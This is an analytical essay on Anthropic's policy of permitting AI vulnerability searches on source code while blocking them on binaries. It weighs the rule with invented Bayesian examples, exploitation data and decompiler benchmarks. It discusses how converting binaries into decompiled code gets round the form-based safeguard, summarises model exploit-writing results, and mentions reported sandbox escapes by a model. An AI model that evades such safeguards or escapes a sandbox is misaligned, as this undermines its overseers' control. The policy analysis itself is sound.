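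The test does not show that the line between source code and binaries separates defenders from attackers, because Anthropic assigned those labels in advance. It treated searches of source code as defensive and searches of binaries as leaning towards malicious use. The test would therefore count the model as right to help an attacker who searches OpenSSL for the next Heartbleed, and right to stop the router engineer. When Anthropic repeated the test for Fable 5.1, it called the set of binary searches "violative", which is true only because its own policy forbids them.

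A better test would label people by something other than the form of the file. Anthropic could compare the accounts it has banned for attacks with the organisations it has verified as defenders, to see how often each group searches binaries. It monitors traffic for misuse and reviews applications for verified access, so it may already have much of the data. A sample drawn from probe traffic also leaves out requests the probes didn't detect, and a careful attacker's requests are the most likely to be missing.

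### From Fable 5.1 to Fable 5.2

Anthropic kept the rule in the models that followed, but changed how cautiously it applied it.

| Model | Date (2026) | Search of source code | Search of binaries | Safety margin or blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | June, again from July | Blocked if high-uplift, and often otherwise | The same | Wider margin than on earlier models |
| Opus 5 | 24 July | Allowed | Blocked | About 85% fewer interventions expected than on Fable 5 |
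| Fable 5.1 | 1 September | Allowed | Blocked | Fewer false positives than Fable 5 at launch, but more likely to trigger than Opus 5 |
| Opus 5.5 | 22 September | Allowed | Blocked | Same policy as Opus 5, with a temporarily wider margin |
| Fable 5.2 | November | No change reported | No change reported | About 60% fewer cyber blocks than Fable 5.1 |

Fable 5.1 was better at cyber work than any model Anthropic had released before, so the company made its safeguards more cautious. On searches for vulnerabilities, Fable 5.1 did about as well as Opus 5 had at launch. On ordinary defensive coding, which Anthropic lists as benign, it blocked more than Opus 5 did. The extra caution therefore mostly hindered people patching and configuring systems, rather than those hunting for flaws.

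Three weeks later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 announced the same cyber policy as Opus 5's, but with a wider margin while the company worked on false positives. Customers who upgraded from Opus 5 therefore kept the same official permissions but probably had more requests blocked. Anthropic's launch post, *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), presents this as a selling point, stating that the model "comes with the safeguards we've developed for our most capable models".

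In July, Anthropic stressed that it did not intend to block all cybersecurity work. By 6 October it was blunter, writing in *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) that the safeguards on its generally available models "block most cyber work" and that it was still trying to reduce false positives for secure coding. The statements are compatible, but a security professional choosing a model to buy would draw very different conclusions from them.

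The trend reversed with Fable 5.2. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* that Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1 in early use, with cybersecurity blocks down about 60% and biology blocks down about 40%. If nearly all blocks fell into those two groups, these figures imply that about three in four of Fable 5.1's blocks concerned cybersecurity. Anthropic considers the new safeguards just as robust, which would mean that most of the removed blocks had not prevented harm.

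Pogorelec lists penetration testing and exploit generation among the tasks that Fable 5.2 still blocks, but does not mention binaries. Anthropic may well have kept its distinction between source code and binaries, since it had reaffirmed it twice in September, but a 60% fall could also include some loosening of that rule.

Anthropic has extended its preference for source code to its strongest models. Its Claude Security product scans a company's code for vulnerabilities and watches its repositories for changes. The product is available to any customer on the enterprise plan and runs on Mythos 5.2, which has looser safeguards than Fable 5.2. Organisations normally need verification to use Mythos 5.2 directly, but enterprise customers can use Anthropic's best model for finding bugs on their source code without verification if they do so through Claude Security.

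### "Your own source code"

The system cards do not restrict whose source code a user may search. Anthropic's help page of October 2026, however, describes the permitted work as finding vulnerabilities in "your own source code". Read literally, this wording would forbid much that the cards allow.

Most applications depend on dozens of open-source libraries. A developer who cares about security should check those too, and the 500 flaws Anthropic found in February 2026 were in other people's libraries. A rule that users must own the code they search, if applied literally, would stop the developer from checking them, which is almost certainly not the intention. It would also stop a thief from searching a bank's stolen source code, which the system cards allow. That would do some good, because having the source is itself suspicious when the code is stolen.

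The classifiers can't enforce the condition because neither the probe nor the language model behind it can determine who owns a file. At most, they can detect hints in the conversation, such as a copyright notice in another company's name, but copyright notices are also common in honest work. The help page is most likely meant to describe the typical user, not to add a rule.

Verified organisations may use their access for security work on their own code, products and infrastructure, but they need separate approval before using it on a customer's systems. Anthropic can enforce this limit because it has checked who they are and can withdraw their access. If the same limit applied to unverified users, it would depend on their conscience.

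### Malware analysis

The help page also conflicts with the July categories. In July, Anthropic listed malware reverse engineering among the benign tasks that Fable 5's classifiers were not supposed to block. In October, it warned that its classifiers may interrupt "malware analysis" on the generally available models, and advised professionals whose work they block to apply for verification.

The safety margin can explain this without a change of policy. Anthropic said in July that some benign work would be blocked, probably as false positives. But a company that tells a whole profession to apply for an exemption no longer treats those blocks as occasional accidents.

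The rule on binaries probably makes the problem worse. Malware usually reaches an analyst as a binary, since its creators have no reason to share the source. To learn what it does, she disassembles it, traces how data flows through it and notes where it handles input badly. Someone looking for an exploitable flaw in a commercial product does much the same, so for most of the session a classifier would have little except the user's stated purpose to tell the two apart, and an attacker could copy the analyst's.

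Reverse engineering malware and searching it for vulnerabilities are sometimes the same task. Analysts occasionally find mistakes in the way a piece of ransomware encrypts files, and use them to recover victims' data without paying the ransom. Reverse engineering the ransomware is benign under the July categories. But looking for a flaw in it is vulnerability discovery in a compiled binary, which the classifiers are supposed to block, even though only the criminal who wrote the ransomware benefits from keeping the flaw secret.

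## How well the form of the material predicts harm

Anthropic blocks searches of binaries because it believes attackers make an unusually large share of them. Even if that is true, most of the people it blocks may be innocent, depending on how rare attackers are.

### From binary to attacker

Bayes' theorem, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the strength of the inference:

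posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the odds that a request is malicious before anyone looks at the file. The likelihood ratio is the share of malicious requests that involve binaries, divided by the share of benign requests that do. The posterior odds are the odds that the request is malicious once the file is known to be a binary.

The numbers in this example are invented because Anthropic has not published real ones. Suppose a model receives 1,000,000 requests to search for vulnerabilities, and 1,000 of them are malicious. Suppose also that 60% of the malicious requests and 10% of the benign ones involve binaries.

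| | Malicious | Benign |
|---|---|---|
| Binary (blocked) | 600 | 99,900 |
| Source code (allowed) | 400 | 899,100 |

The prior odds are 1 to 999 and the likelihood ratio is 6, so the posterior odds are 6 to 999, or about 1 to 167. The block stops 600 malicious requests and misses 400, but it also stops 99,900 benign ones. This means 99.4% of the requests it blocks are benign, even though the form of the file is quite strong evidence.

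### When the block is worth its cost

Let *H* be the average harm from answering a malicious request, and *C* the average harm from blocking an innocent one. Stopping 600 malicious requests is worth blocking 99,900 innocent ones if 600 × *H* is greater than 99,900 × *C*, so *H* must be more than 166.5 times *C*.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a block costs an innocent user $20 in lost time. The total cost is about $2 million, so the block is worthwhile if the average malicious request would have caused more than $3,330 of damage. If one malicious request in 100 led to a $1 million break-in, the average would be $10,000 and the block would easily be justified.

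That calculation assumes a blocked attacker gives up. If nine in ten get the same help elsewhere, the block prevents only a tenth of the harm, the break-even point rises to $33,300, and the block no longer pays. Attackers do have alternatives, including open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without a company's classifiers. In *To the Frontier and Back Again*, McIntosh (2026) describes using frontier models to find a previously unknown flaw in Windows in 76 minutes, with some human help. He then tried the same search with open-weight models. GLM succeeded unaided, most of the others needed a nudge, and most of the models built a working demonstration of the flaw. Microsoft doesn't publish the Windows source code, so he was almost certainly working from binaries.

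The calculation also counts only the inconvenience of blocking innocent requests, not the security improvements some of them would have led to. If one in 10,000 innocent requests would have led to a repair that prevented a $1 million break-in, blocking each one costs another $100 on average. The break-even point then rises to almost $20,000, even if every blocked attacker gives up.

A company that blocks binaries must also explain why it doesn't block source code. In the example, blocking source code would stop 400 malicious requests and 899,100 benign ones, or about 2,248 innocent requests for each malicious one. If *H* is less than 167 times *C*, the company should allow both kinds of search. If it is more than 2,248 times *C*, the company should block both. Anthropic's rule is the best of these policies only between those two figures, and the size of that range depends on the likelihood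 ratio:

| Share of malicious requests that involve binaries | Likelihood ratio | Innocent requests per malicious one, among binaries | Innocent requests per malicious one, among source code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 6 | 167 | 2,248 |
| 30% | 3 | 333 | 1,284 |
| 10% | 1 | 999 | 999 |
| 5% | 0.5 | 1,998 | 946 |

The share of benign requests that involve binaries is 10% throughout. If the likelihood ratio is 1, the range disappears, because the form of the material doesn't help distinguish attackers from other people. If the ratio is below 1, the company would do better to block source code and allow binaries. The case for the rule therefore depends on whether attackers send binaries much more often than other people. The range also widens if blocking a developer does more harm than blocking someone with a binary, as Anthropic seems to believe.

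### Who has the source and who has only the binary

The argument that the form of the material predicts harm rests on who has the source code. A company that sells a program but keeps its source code private can read that code, so it would seldom choose to search the binary, which is harder to read. Most of the people searching the binary are therefore outsiders. Anthropic makes this argument briefly in the system card for Opus 5, which ties binary searches to "attackers without source code access".

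Someone with the source code can also fix the flaws a model finds in it. A customer with only a binary can report a flaw, disconnect the device or buy another one, but usually can't fix the program. Flaws found in source code are therefore more likely to be fixed, which is a reason to treat searches of source code and binaries differently even if attackers were equally common among the people requesting each.

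Owners who search their own software with a strong model also find many flaws. According to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026), Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations access to Anthropic's restricted models, turned up at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July 2026. Many of these organisations develop widely used software and presumably searched mostly their own source code. A rule that kept ordinary developers from doing the same would give up a very large security benefit.

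Honest outsiders often have permission, too. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* covers flaws the company finds in open-source software, and in closed software where it "has obtained appropriate authorization". A researcher with a similar agreement could show it when applying for verified access, which an intruder could not do.

The weak step in the argument is treating outsiders as attackers, because several kinds of outsider have good reasons to search a binary. The argument also overlooks the several kinds of attacker who have source code.

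| Who is searching | What they usually have | Result under Anthropic's rule |
|---|---|---|
| Developer of a closed product | Source | Allowed |
| Maintainer or user of an open-source library | Source | Allowed |
| Attacker looking for flaws in open-source software | Source | Allowed |
| Attacker who has stolen a company's source | Source | Allowed |
| Attacker looking for flaws in a closed product | Binary | Blocked |
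| Analyst looking for mistakes in ransomware | Binary | Blocked |
| Researcher studying a device's firmware | Binary | Blocked |
| Customer checking a product they depend on | Binary | Blocked |

Anthropic recognises some of this work as legitimate in its own programme for verified users. The Hacker News reports that the programme's Defense Access tier covers incident response, malware reverse engineering, and the analysis and validation of vulnerabilities. McIntosh also worked from a binary as an outsider, and he described his Windows hunt to a conference audience in Sydney in September, which suggests that his purpose was legitimate. Courts in the United States and Europe have accepted the lack of source code as a reason for reading a binary.

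Outsiders also read source code, for good and bad reasons. *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser in two weeks in early 2026. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, rated 14 of them as high-severity, equal to almost a fifth of all the high-severity flaws it fixed in 2025. Anthropic could search the code because Mozilla publishes it, and an attacker could have run the same search.

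Repairing flaws takes time, and attackers can exploit them in the meantime. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports more than 29,000 candidate flaws in important software projects over six months, of which people had reviewed only about 6,000. Many of the remaining 23,000 or so will be false alarms or duplicates. But any real ones remain until someone confirms and fixes them, and an attacker with a comparable model could find them in the same public code.

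Some attackers also obtain the source code of closed products. In 2025, a Chinese espionage campaign using malware called BRICKSTORM stole intellectual property from technology companies, potentially including source code. Google's threat analysts suggest in *Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026) that the attackers could use the stolen material to find new flaws in the victims' products.

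Public source code can also expose flaws in closed products. Anthropic's *Finding and fixing an 18-year-old vulnerability in server firmware* (2026) concerns EDK II, an open-source project that most server firmware is built on. The rule lets anyone search EDK II for flaws, and a flaw found there may be present in machines whose owners have only a binary. Anthropic expects the fix to take months to reach deployed machines. In the meantime, the rule doesn't allow an administrator to search the firmware binaries on her own servers.

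### What attackers exploit

If attackers concentrate on closed products, they probably work from binaries more often than developers do. Records of real attacks offer some support for this, though they don't sort flaws by whether the product's source code was public.

Charrier and colleagues counted 90 zero-days in 2025, meaning flaws that attackers exploited before a patch was available. Operating systems accounted for 39, and security and networking products for 21. SecurityWeek's *Google: Half of 2025’s 90 Exploited Zero-Days Aimed at Enterprises* lists Microsoft (25), Google (11) and Apple (8) as the leading vendors.

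Microsoft and most makers of firewalls and similar equipment sell most of their products without source code. If those two groups hardly overlap, they account for 46 of the 90, or about half. The true share of closed products is probably somewhat higher, because much of Apple's software and many business applications are closed too. But the labels "open" and "closed" are rough, since Google's Chrome and Android are built mainly from public code, Apple publishes parts of its systems, and many closed firewalls contain open-source components.

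VulnCheck, a security firm, keeps a wider list that also includes flaws attackers exploited after a patch came out. Garrity's *State of Exploitation 2026* counted 884 flaws with first evidence of exploitation in 2025. Attackers most often targeted network edge devices, such as firewalls and VPN equipment, which sit between a private network and the internet. Next came content management systems, which run websites, and then other open-source software. CyberScoop reports that edge devices made up 191 of the 672 affected products. It also reports that attackers have copies of the devices' software and analyse it with fully automated systems, which is the activity Anthropic wants to keep its models out of.

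Garrity's *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* counted 495 newly exploited flaws in the first half of 2026, a third of them in content management systems. Many were in plugins for WordPress, the most popular of these systems. WordPress plugins are mostly written in PHP, which websites run directly from source code, so anyone who installs a plugin can read its source. You can therefore tell almost nothing about who someone is from the fact that they have a plugin's source code.

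Differences in reporting explain part of the contrast. Garrity links a rise in exploited flaws since 2024 to security firms that began cataloguing many more flaws in WordPress plugins. The official US catalogue, run by the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), added only 245 flaws in 2025, most of them in products common in federal agencies. BetaNews' *KEV catalog missing 88 percent of exploits* reports Miggo Security research that found CISA's catalogue covers only a small part of the risk in open-source software. Anyone who relied on CISA's catalogue alone would therefore overestimate how much attackers prefer closed products.

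Google's count of zero-days is the most relevant to a rule about finding flaws, because these are the cases where somebody on the attacking side had to find or buy a secret flaw. Those flaws tend to be in closed products. In VulnCheck's data for early 2026, attackers exploited only 23% of the flaws on or before the day the public catalogue entry appeared. For the other 77%, an attacker could have read the description, so blocking the search for new flaws would have made little difference, though blocking the writing of exploits might have helped.

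These figures make a likelihood ratio above 1 plausible. If about half of attackers' searches involve binaries, and most people who ask a public model to check code are developers with their own source, the invented 60% and 10% may be roughly right. But both are guesses, the first based on the products attackers targeted and the second on common sense. Records of successful attacks leave out attackers who failed, and they don't show how many defenders were searching the same products.

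The catalogues also don't show who usually finds and reports flaws in closed software. Garrity lists 118 organisations that were first to report an exploitation in 2025, but they may not have found the flaws that were exploited. Without data on who finds these flaws, it is hard to say how much honest work a block on binaries prevents.

Many of the attackers behind zero-days would also be hard to stop. Google could attribute fewer than half of the 90 zero-days. It attributed more of these to companies that sell spyware to governments than to traditional state espionage groups. Both kinds of attacker can hire specialists to read binaries and can run their own models. Google linked nine zero-days to criminals seeking money, who are more likely to depend on a commercial model.

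Nine is a small number, but criminals can do a lot of damage with one flaw. In 2025 an extortion group exploited Oracle's E-Business Suite, a commercial package for running company operations, from as early as 9 August, weeks before a patch was available. The group then sent many emails to executives at numerous organisations, claiming to have stolen their data. If blocking binaries prevented even one campaign like that a year, it would justify interrupting a great many customers.

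Most software flaws are never exploited. Garrity found evidence of exploitation for only 14 of 1,061 published flaws found with AI, or 1.3%, about the same rate as for flaws in general. The 14 included flaws in both closed-source products, such as Windows, and open-source ones, such as Linux. These figures are weak evidence about flaws that attackers find and keep secret, because published flaws usually come with a patch and attackers have no reason to publish the flaws they find.

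### Finding flaws and exploiting them

Anthropic's tests of Opus 5 bear on the related question of whether a company can let people search for flaws while keeping them from attacking anyone. Two of the tests compare Opus 5 with Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5.

In OSS-Fuzz, the model gets one of about 830 entry points into open-source programs and must find a flaw without a hint about where it is. A crash earns a score of 0.2, and the score rises with the control the model gains, up to 1.0 for taking over what the program does next. In Firefox 147, the model gets 50 groups of crashes that an earlier model found in that browser version and must turn one into a working exploit. Anthropic ran five trials for each group, 250 in all. Anthropic switched off its safeguards for both tests, so the results measure the model's ability rather than what a customer could obtain.

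| Result | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSS-Fuzz, targets with a score above zero | 38.5% | 79.4% | 80% |
| OSS-Fuzz, complete exploits | 0 | 4 | 13 |
| Firefox 147, trials with at least partial progress | 68.8% | 87.2% | 90.0% |
| Firefox 147, trials with a full exploit | 8.8% | 52.4% | 88.4% |

Anthropic concludes from the OSS-Fuzz and Firefox 147 tests that Opus 5 finds flaws almost as well as Mythos 5 but exploits them less well. OSS-Fuzz supports both claims. Firefox 147 is good evidence only for the claim about exploitation, because the model starts with crashes that another model has already found.

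The gap is useful for Anthropic's policy. A developer using Opus 5 gets a model nearly as good at finding bugs as the company's best in July, while an attacker who got past the classifiers would get one that is weaker at writing exploits. But Anthropic still needs the classifiers, because Opus 5 produced a full exploit in more than half of the Firefox trials, about six times as often as Opus 4.8. The test did leave out some of the browser's defences. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, also found Opus 5 about as capable as Mythos 5 in simulated attacks on small company networks. Those networks had weaknesses such as outdated software and reused passwords, which an intruder can exploit with known methods.

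Neither test supports treating source code more permissively than binaries. Both used open-source programs, and the results support a line between finding a flaw and exploiting it. If finding flaws is safe enough to permit because exploiting them is harder and the classifiers block it, the same reasoning applies to flaws in binaries. The engineer with the 200 routers could get a list of flaws without getting an exploit. To justify blocking her search as well, Anthropic has to rely on its claim about who searches binaries, or argue that some attackers need only the list because they have their own people to write exploits. The second argument is reasonable, but it applies to open-source software too.

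How much the block withholds also depends on how well models read binaries. If they are much worse at it than at reading source code, the block hinders honest users little and prevents little harm. Both effects are much larger if models read binaries nearly as well. OSS-Fuzz, Firefox 147 and CyberGym don't show which is the case, because none of them tests a model on the same flaw in both source and binary form. Anthropic has also stopped using CyberGym because the best models score close to the maximum.

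There is good evidence that strong models can work without source code. Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview, an earlier restricted model, could reverse-engineer closed software and develop exploits for it. McIntosh's Windows flaw is further evidence. Performance on both forms has probably improved since July. Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*, reports that Anthropic's November model is better at finding vulnerabilities.

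### The attack chains of October 2026

Results from a stronger model give a rough check on whether the danger lies in closed software. Anthropic's *Discovering and exploiting vulnerabilities in critical, real-world software with Claude* (2026) describes five attacks that an unreleased model put together, most of them against browsers and operating systems that billions of people use. The attacks were lab tests, and vendors have patched the flaws Anthropic reported, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic's Unreleased AI Model Chains Flaws* (2026).

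| Target | Is the source public? | What the attack achieved |
|---|---|---|
| Chrome | Mostly | Ran the attacker's code after one click |
| Safari | Partly | Completed a chain of exploits after one click |
| Android | Mostly | Got past the lock screen |
| Windows | No | Knocked a machine out of service remotely |
| Linux | Yes | Ran the attacker's code remotely with no click at all |

The attack on Linux, the most open of the targets, was arguably the worst of the five because it required no action from the victim. The attack on Windows, the only fully closed target, stopped the machine from working but did not take control of it. Five cases chosen by the company that built the model are far too few to show that open software is more dangerous, but they are evidence against the idea that searching public source code is inherently harmless. If Anthropic let everyone use a model this strong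 on source code, it would be relying almost entirely on its block on writing exploits and on maintainers fixing flaws before attackers could use them.

The results also show why the best rule can change as models improve. A better model increases both the harm an attacker can do with each answer and the answer's value to a defender. If the harm grows faster than the value, the ratio of *H* to *C* could exceed 2,248, the upper figure in the invented example, and the company would have reason to restrict source code as well. Anthropic's rule may therefore have been right for Opus 5 but wrong for the model that attacked Linux.

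### Who benefits from withholding the source

Zvi Mowshowitz raised a different objection, that the rule "favors those who only share their compiled binaries". He didn't elaborate, but two router manufacturers can illustrate the point. If one publishes its firmware's source code and the other ships only binaries, anyone with a Claude account can search the first company's routers for flaws, but needs verified access to search the second's. The second company can still use the same model on its own source code, so it gets the same help as its competitor, while fewer outsiders can use the model to search its routers for flaws.

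Outsiders can also help a project, as when Mozilla received a list of 22 flaws from people who didn't work there. Anthropic also offers open-source projects free periodic scans by its strongest models, which partly makes up for the exposure that comes with public source code. Companies already keep their source private to protect their business, so few would do so just because of one AI developer's rule.

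The closed company's customers lose most. They can't search the product for flaws without verification, so they have to trust the manufacturer to do it. A conscientious manufacturer will, but a careless one can leave the flaws in place, knowing that honest outsiders will find it harder to embarrass the company. Meanwhile, spyware firms and espionage groups will keep reading its binaries with their own tools.

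## Turning one form into another

A rule about form restrains only people who can't convert what they have into another form, or who don't think it's worth the trouble. The volunteers who scanned the PGP books thought it was worth the trouble. An artifact rule for software is therefore weaker the easier it is to convert the forbidden form into the permitted one.

### When converting is worth it

Suppose a model's help with a program is worth *V* to somebody, a share *r* of that value survives when they convert the program to the permitted form, and the conversion costs *c*. They convert if

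*rV* > *c*

and otherwise give up. If *r* is 0.8 and *c* is $500, the break-even value is 500 / 0.8, or $625.

| Value of the help (*V*) | Value after conversion (*rV*) | Decision | What the person ends up with | Share of *V* lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | $8,000 | Converts | $7,500 | 25% |
| $1,000 | $800 | Converts | $300 | 70% |
| $300 | $240 | Gives up | Nothing | 100% |

The barrier can most deter people who have little to gain, and honest people may well have less to gain than attackers. An extortionist keeps the ransom, whereas a researcher who finds a flaw in a router might get a small bounty while most of the benefit goes to the router's owners. *V* includes only the searcher's own gain, so a search worth $50,000 to the public won't happen if it is worth only $300 to the one person willing to do it.

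Hobbyists are an obvious low-stakes case. According to KIberblick's *Coding-Agenten bremsen Reverse Engineering aus* (2026), people used Reverse Engineer Anything, an add-on for the coding agents Claude Code and Codex, to reverse-engineer their smart TVs' firmware and their 3D printers' network protocols. Within a month, users were reporting blocks. VPNLab.io's *Codex and Claude users hit blocks on reverse engineering* (2026) adds that OpenAI warned or banned some Codex users for "cyber abuse", including one who had studied Samsung TVs, and that an OpenAI engineer later called the blocks "mostly accidental". Few people would spend $500 to learn what their television sends to its manufacturer. In *'Reverse Engineer Anything'*, Koebler (2026) expects such work to move to open-weight models that run on the owner's computer.

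Conversion also changes the result of the earlier example, in which a block on binaries stopped 600 malicious requests and 99,900 benign ones. Suppose half of those attackers convert their files, but only a fifth of the honest users do. The block now stops 300 malicious requests and 79,920 benign ones, so the number of benign requests blocked for each malicious one rises from 167 to 266.

A defender of the rule can reply that attackers with little at stake also give up. Many intruders are opportunists who would rather try an easier target than spend a day on a difficult file, and a rule that stops them is useful even if a spyware company ignores it. The strength of this reply depends on how much of the damage opportunists do, which the formula doesn't measure.

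A company can also see any conversion steps that happen on its own service. Decompiler output is recognisable because it contains placeholder names and types that few programmers would choose. An account that submits such code from 30 different commercial products is easy to distinguish from a developer working on one codebase. So even an easy conversion can help a monitor decide which accounts to examine more closely, although some of them will belong to professional malware analysts.

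However, the casual attacker may not have to pay the full cost, because once one person has recovered a program's code and shared it, everyone else can download it. If 100 people split the $500, each pays $5 and the break-even value drops to $6.25. A user who values the code at $300 would then go ahead, whatever their reason for wanting it.

### How good decompilation has become

Researchers mostly judge decompilers by whether the recovered code compiles (re-compilation) and whether it then gives the right answers on a set of sample inputs (re-execution). Neither test measures how easily a person can read the code, so *CODEFUSE-DEBENCH* (2026) evaluates readability in a separate phase.

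The first language-model decompilers, from 2024 and 2025, mostly made a single attempt at each function. LLM4Decompile, a coding model further trained on compiled programs, translated either raw assembly or Ghidra's output into C. DeGPT prompted GPT-3.5 to simplify the structure of Ghidra's output, rename variables and add comments. Kohli and colleagues ran these and later systems on 500 C functions, each compiled in 90 ways, covering every combination of nine processor types and five optimisation levels, with and without the symbol table.

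| System | Published | Input | Compiles and can be called correctly | Passes re-execution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nova | 2025 | Assembly | 9% | 3% |
| LLM4Decompile | 2024 | Assembly | 14% | 5% |
| DeGPT | 2024 | Ghidra output | 30% | 25% |
| LLM4Decompile | 2024 | Ghidra output | 42% | 26% |
| SK2Decompile | 2026 | Ghidra output | 53% | 33% |
| FidelityGPT | 2026 | Ghidra output | 47% | 35% |
| Agent4Decompile | 2026 | Ghidra output | 64% | 58% |

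Starting from Ghidra's output helped a lot, because Ghidra has already done the mechanical part of the translation. Agent4Decompile did best because it compiles and runs each attempt, gives the model the errors and has it try again. Results got steadily worse as the compiler optimised more aggressively, and Agent4Decompile scored only 41% on the small processors common in connected devices. Results were much worse for programs written in other languages. When a general-purpose model tried to recover Rust from Rust binaries, only about 1% of its attempts worked, even with a round of feedback from compiler errors.

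These scores understate what the best models can do, because the systems that rely on a general-purpose model all used Gemma 4, an open-weight model with 31 billion parameters. The test is also unfair in places. *ExeBench-FHD* (Ashok, Divakaran and Balachandran, 2026) examines ExeBench, the source of the 500 functions. On most processors, a function that takes a whole number and then a decimal compiles to the same instructions as one that takes them in the opposite order, because the two kinds of number go in separate registers. A real program contains calls that reveal the order, but ExeBench supplies only the function, so even a perfect decompiler has to guess the order.

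ExeBench also omits constants that the compiler stores outside the function. Ashok and colleagues gave OpenAI's commercial model GPT-6 Sol the missing calls and constants for code compiled at a common release setting. The model's re-execution rate on functions that read these constants rose by 10 to 26.5 percentage points, depending on the processor.

Sample inputs can also make a decompiler look better than it is. Liu and colleagues describe a function, `decode6`, that converts a position into coordinates on a grid of six-column bands, the last of which can be narrower. ExeBench's ten sample inputs never reach that last band. SK2Decompile merged the widths of the ordinary and last bands and passed all ten samples, but got only 70 of 100 broader inputs right. Across all the systems, 4.9% of the recovered functions that passed every supplied test still behaved differently from the original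 on some other input.

The danger is that readers can mistake a language model's guesses for facts. Where Ghidra can't identify something, it leaves a visible placeholder, which often stops the code from compiling. A language model fills the gap with a plausible name, type or constant. On 291 functions from real libraries, LLM4Decompile raised the share that compiled from Ghidra's 75% to 90%, but the share that behaved like the original fell from 74% to 62%. Of the 183 functions with known flaws for which it produced code that compiled, 25 no longer crashed on the input that should have crashed them. A person searching that code could miss a real flaw or waste time on one that the model introduced.

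This is the best available evidence on *r*, but it doesn't give a number, so the 0.8 in the example remains an assumption. Most of Ghidra's output for the flawed functions didn't compile, but much of it may still have been usable for a search, because someone looking for a missing length check only needs code that shows the check is missing.

### Models that read the binary directly

A model that understands machine code doesn't need anyone to convert it first. In *The Next Challenge for Agentic Cybersecurity*, Spence, Assaderaghi and colleagues (2026) used SRE-Bench to test how close models are to this. Experts spent more than 5,000 hours writing 19 programs, which average about 17,000 lines each. The programs have never been published, so no model could have seen them in training. They include network software, games, file compressors, firmware and harmless imitations of malware. The researchers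 built 262 binaries from them, each with six tasks that require the model to work out what the program does.

| Model, with public safeguards on | Binaries graded | Completed all six tasks | Average cost | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 181 | 82.3% | $13.50 | 18 minutes |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 254 | 31.5% | $42.50 | 88 minutes |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 223 | 26.9% | $34.70 | 123 minutes |
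| Claude Opus 5 | 256 | 12.5% | $23.60 | 81 minutes |
| GLM-5.2 (open-weight) | 262 | 0% | $26.60 | 149 minutes |

The percentages cover only graded runs, and most of the missing GPT-6 Astra runs were refusals. With safeguards and spending limits off, Astra completed 88.0% of the binaries on an average attempt, and Claude Opus 5.5 completed 82.1%. OpenAI lists the 88.0% beside 12.5% for Claude Opus 5 on Astra's launch page, but the comparison is unfair because the Opus 5 figure comes from the test with safeguards and a spending cap.

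If understanding a medium-sized program costs $13.50, the break-even value at *r* = 0.8 is about $17, and even the user with $300 at stake should go ahead. But only people whom OpenAI or Anthropic allows to use a strong model on a binary can get that price. A hobbyist who has moved to GLM-5.2 pays more per program and gets much less, at least on programs of this difficulty. Access to a capable model is now a bigger barrier than the form of the file, so until open-weight models catch up, Anthropic's restriction will have more effect than one would expect from the price of a decompiler.

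The program's maker also affects the cost. Companies that want to protect a program, and criminals who want to hide one, obfuscate it by scrambling the binary so that analysts struggle to follow it. Spence and colleagues wrote their own protection tools and applied them to most of the programs. GPT-5.6 Sol's average score fell from 4.69 to 2.50 out of six, and Fable 5.1's from 5.33 to 0.32. GPT-6 Astra's average fell by only 0.10 points, but its cost per point rose by half.

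Ordinary compiler optimisation hurt the smaller decompilation systems in Kohli's tests but barely affected the four strongest models on SRE-Bench. Removing the symbols lowered the four weakest models' scores by between 50% and 71% but didn't lower GPT-6 Astra's. The weaker models apparently rely on names to guess what a function does. Whether a binary is hard to read therefore depends on the reader, and a rule-maker who estimated *c* from last year's models would set it much too high.

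### Forms between source and binary

Assembly listings, decompiler output, bytecode, minified JavaScript and smart contracts are all hard to place on either side of Anthropic's line. Bytecode, which Java uses, consists of instructions for a virtual machine, a program that runs other programs. Minified JavaScript is code that a tool has shrunk for faster download by shortening names and removing spaces. A smart contract is a program on a blockchain, where everyone can inspect its bytecode and many developers also publish the source.

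Whether these are source code depends on the definition. "Source code" could mean code that people can read. It could mean the form that programmers prefer for making changes, which is how the GNU General Public License defines it. Or it could mean program text that the author supplied, as opposed to text that somebody reconstructed.

| Form | People can read it | Preferred for editing | Author supplied the text |
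|---|---|---|---|
| Assembly listing | Yes, with training | Only if a programmer wrote it in assembly | Only if a programmer wrote it in assembly |
| Bytecode | No, without a tool | No | No |
| Minified JavaScript | Barely | No | Yes |
| Smart-contract bytecode with published source | No, but the source is readable | No, but the source is | No, but the source is available |
| Decompiler output | Usually | Sometimes, if the original is gone | No |

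Assembly causes problems for all three definitions. Programmers still write some routines in assembly, usually for speed or to control hardware, and a disassembler can produce nearly the same lines from a binary. A definition based on authorship or editing would classify two nearly identical files differently, and one based on readability would treat every disassembled binary as source.

Tools also weaken a definition based on readability faster than any other. Bytecode, for example, often keeps more names and types than machine code and is easier to decompile. Of the 19 language-model methods that Kohli and colleagues found in leading publications, six handled bytecode, including several for smart contracts. If the definition included anything people can read with a free tool, it would cover almost everything in the table.

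A website's owner sends minified JavaScript to every visitor. It is in a language that programmers write, but nobody would choose to edit it in that form. Decompiler output is often easier to follow, but it didn't come from the author. Neither fits well under a rule meant to help developers check their own work, since the developer has the original code and the visitor has only the minified copy.

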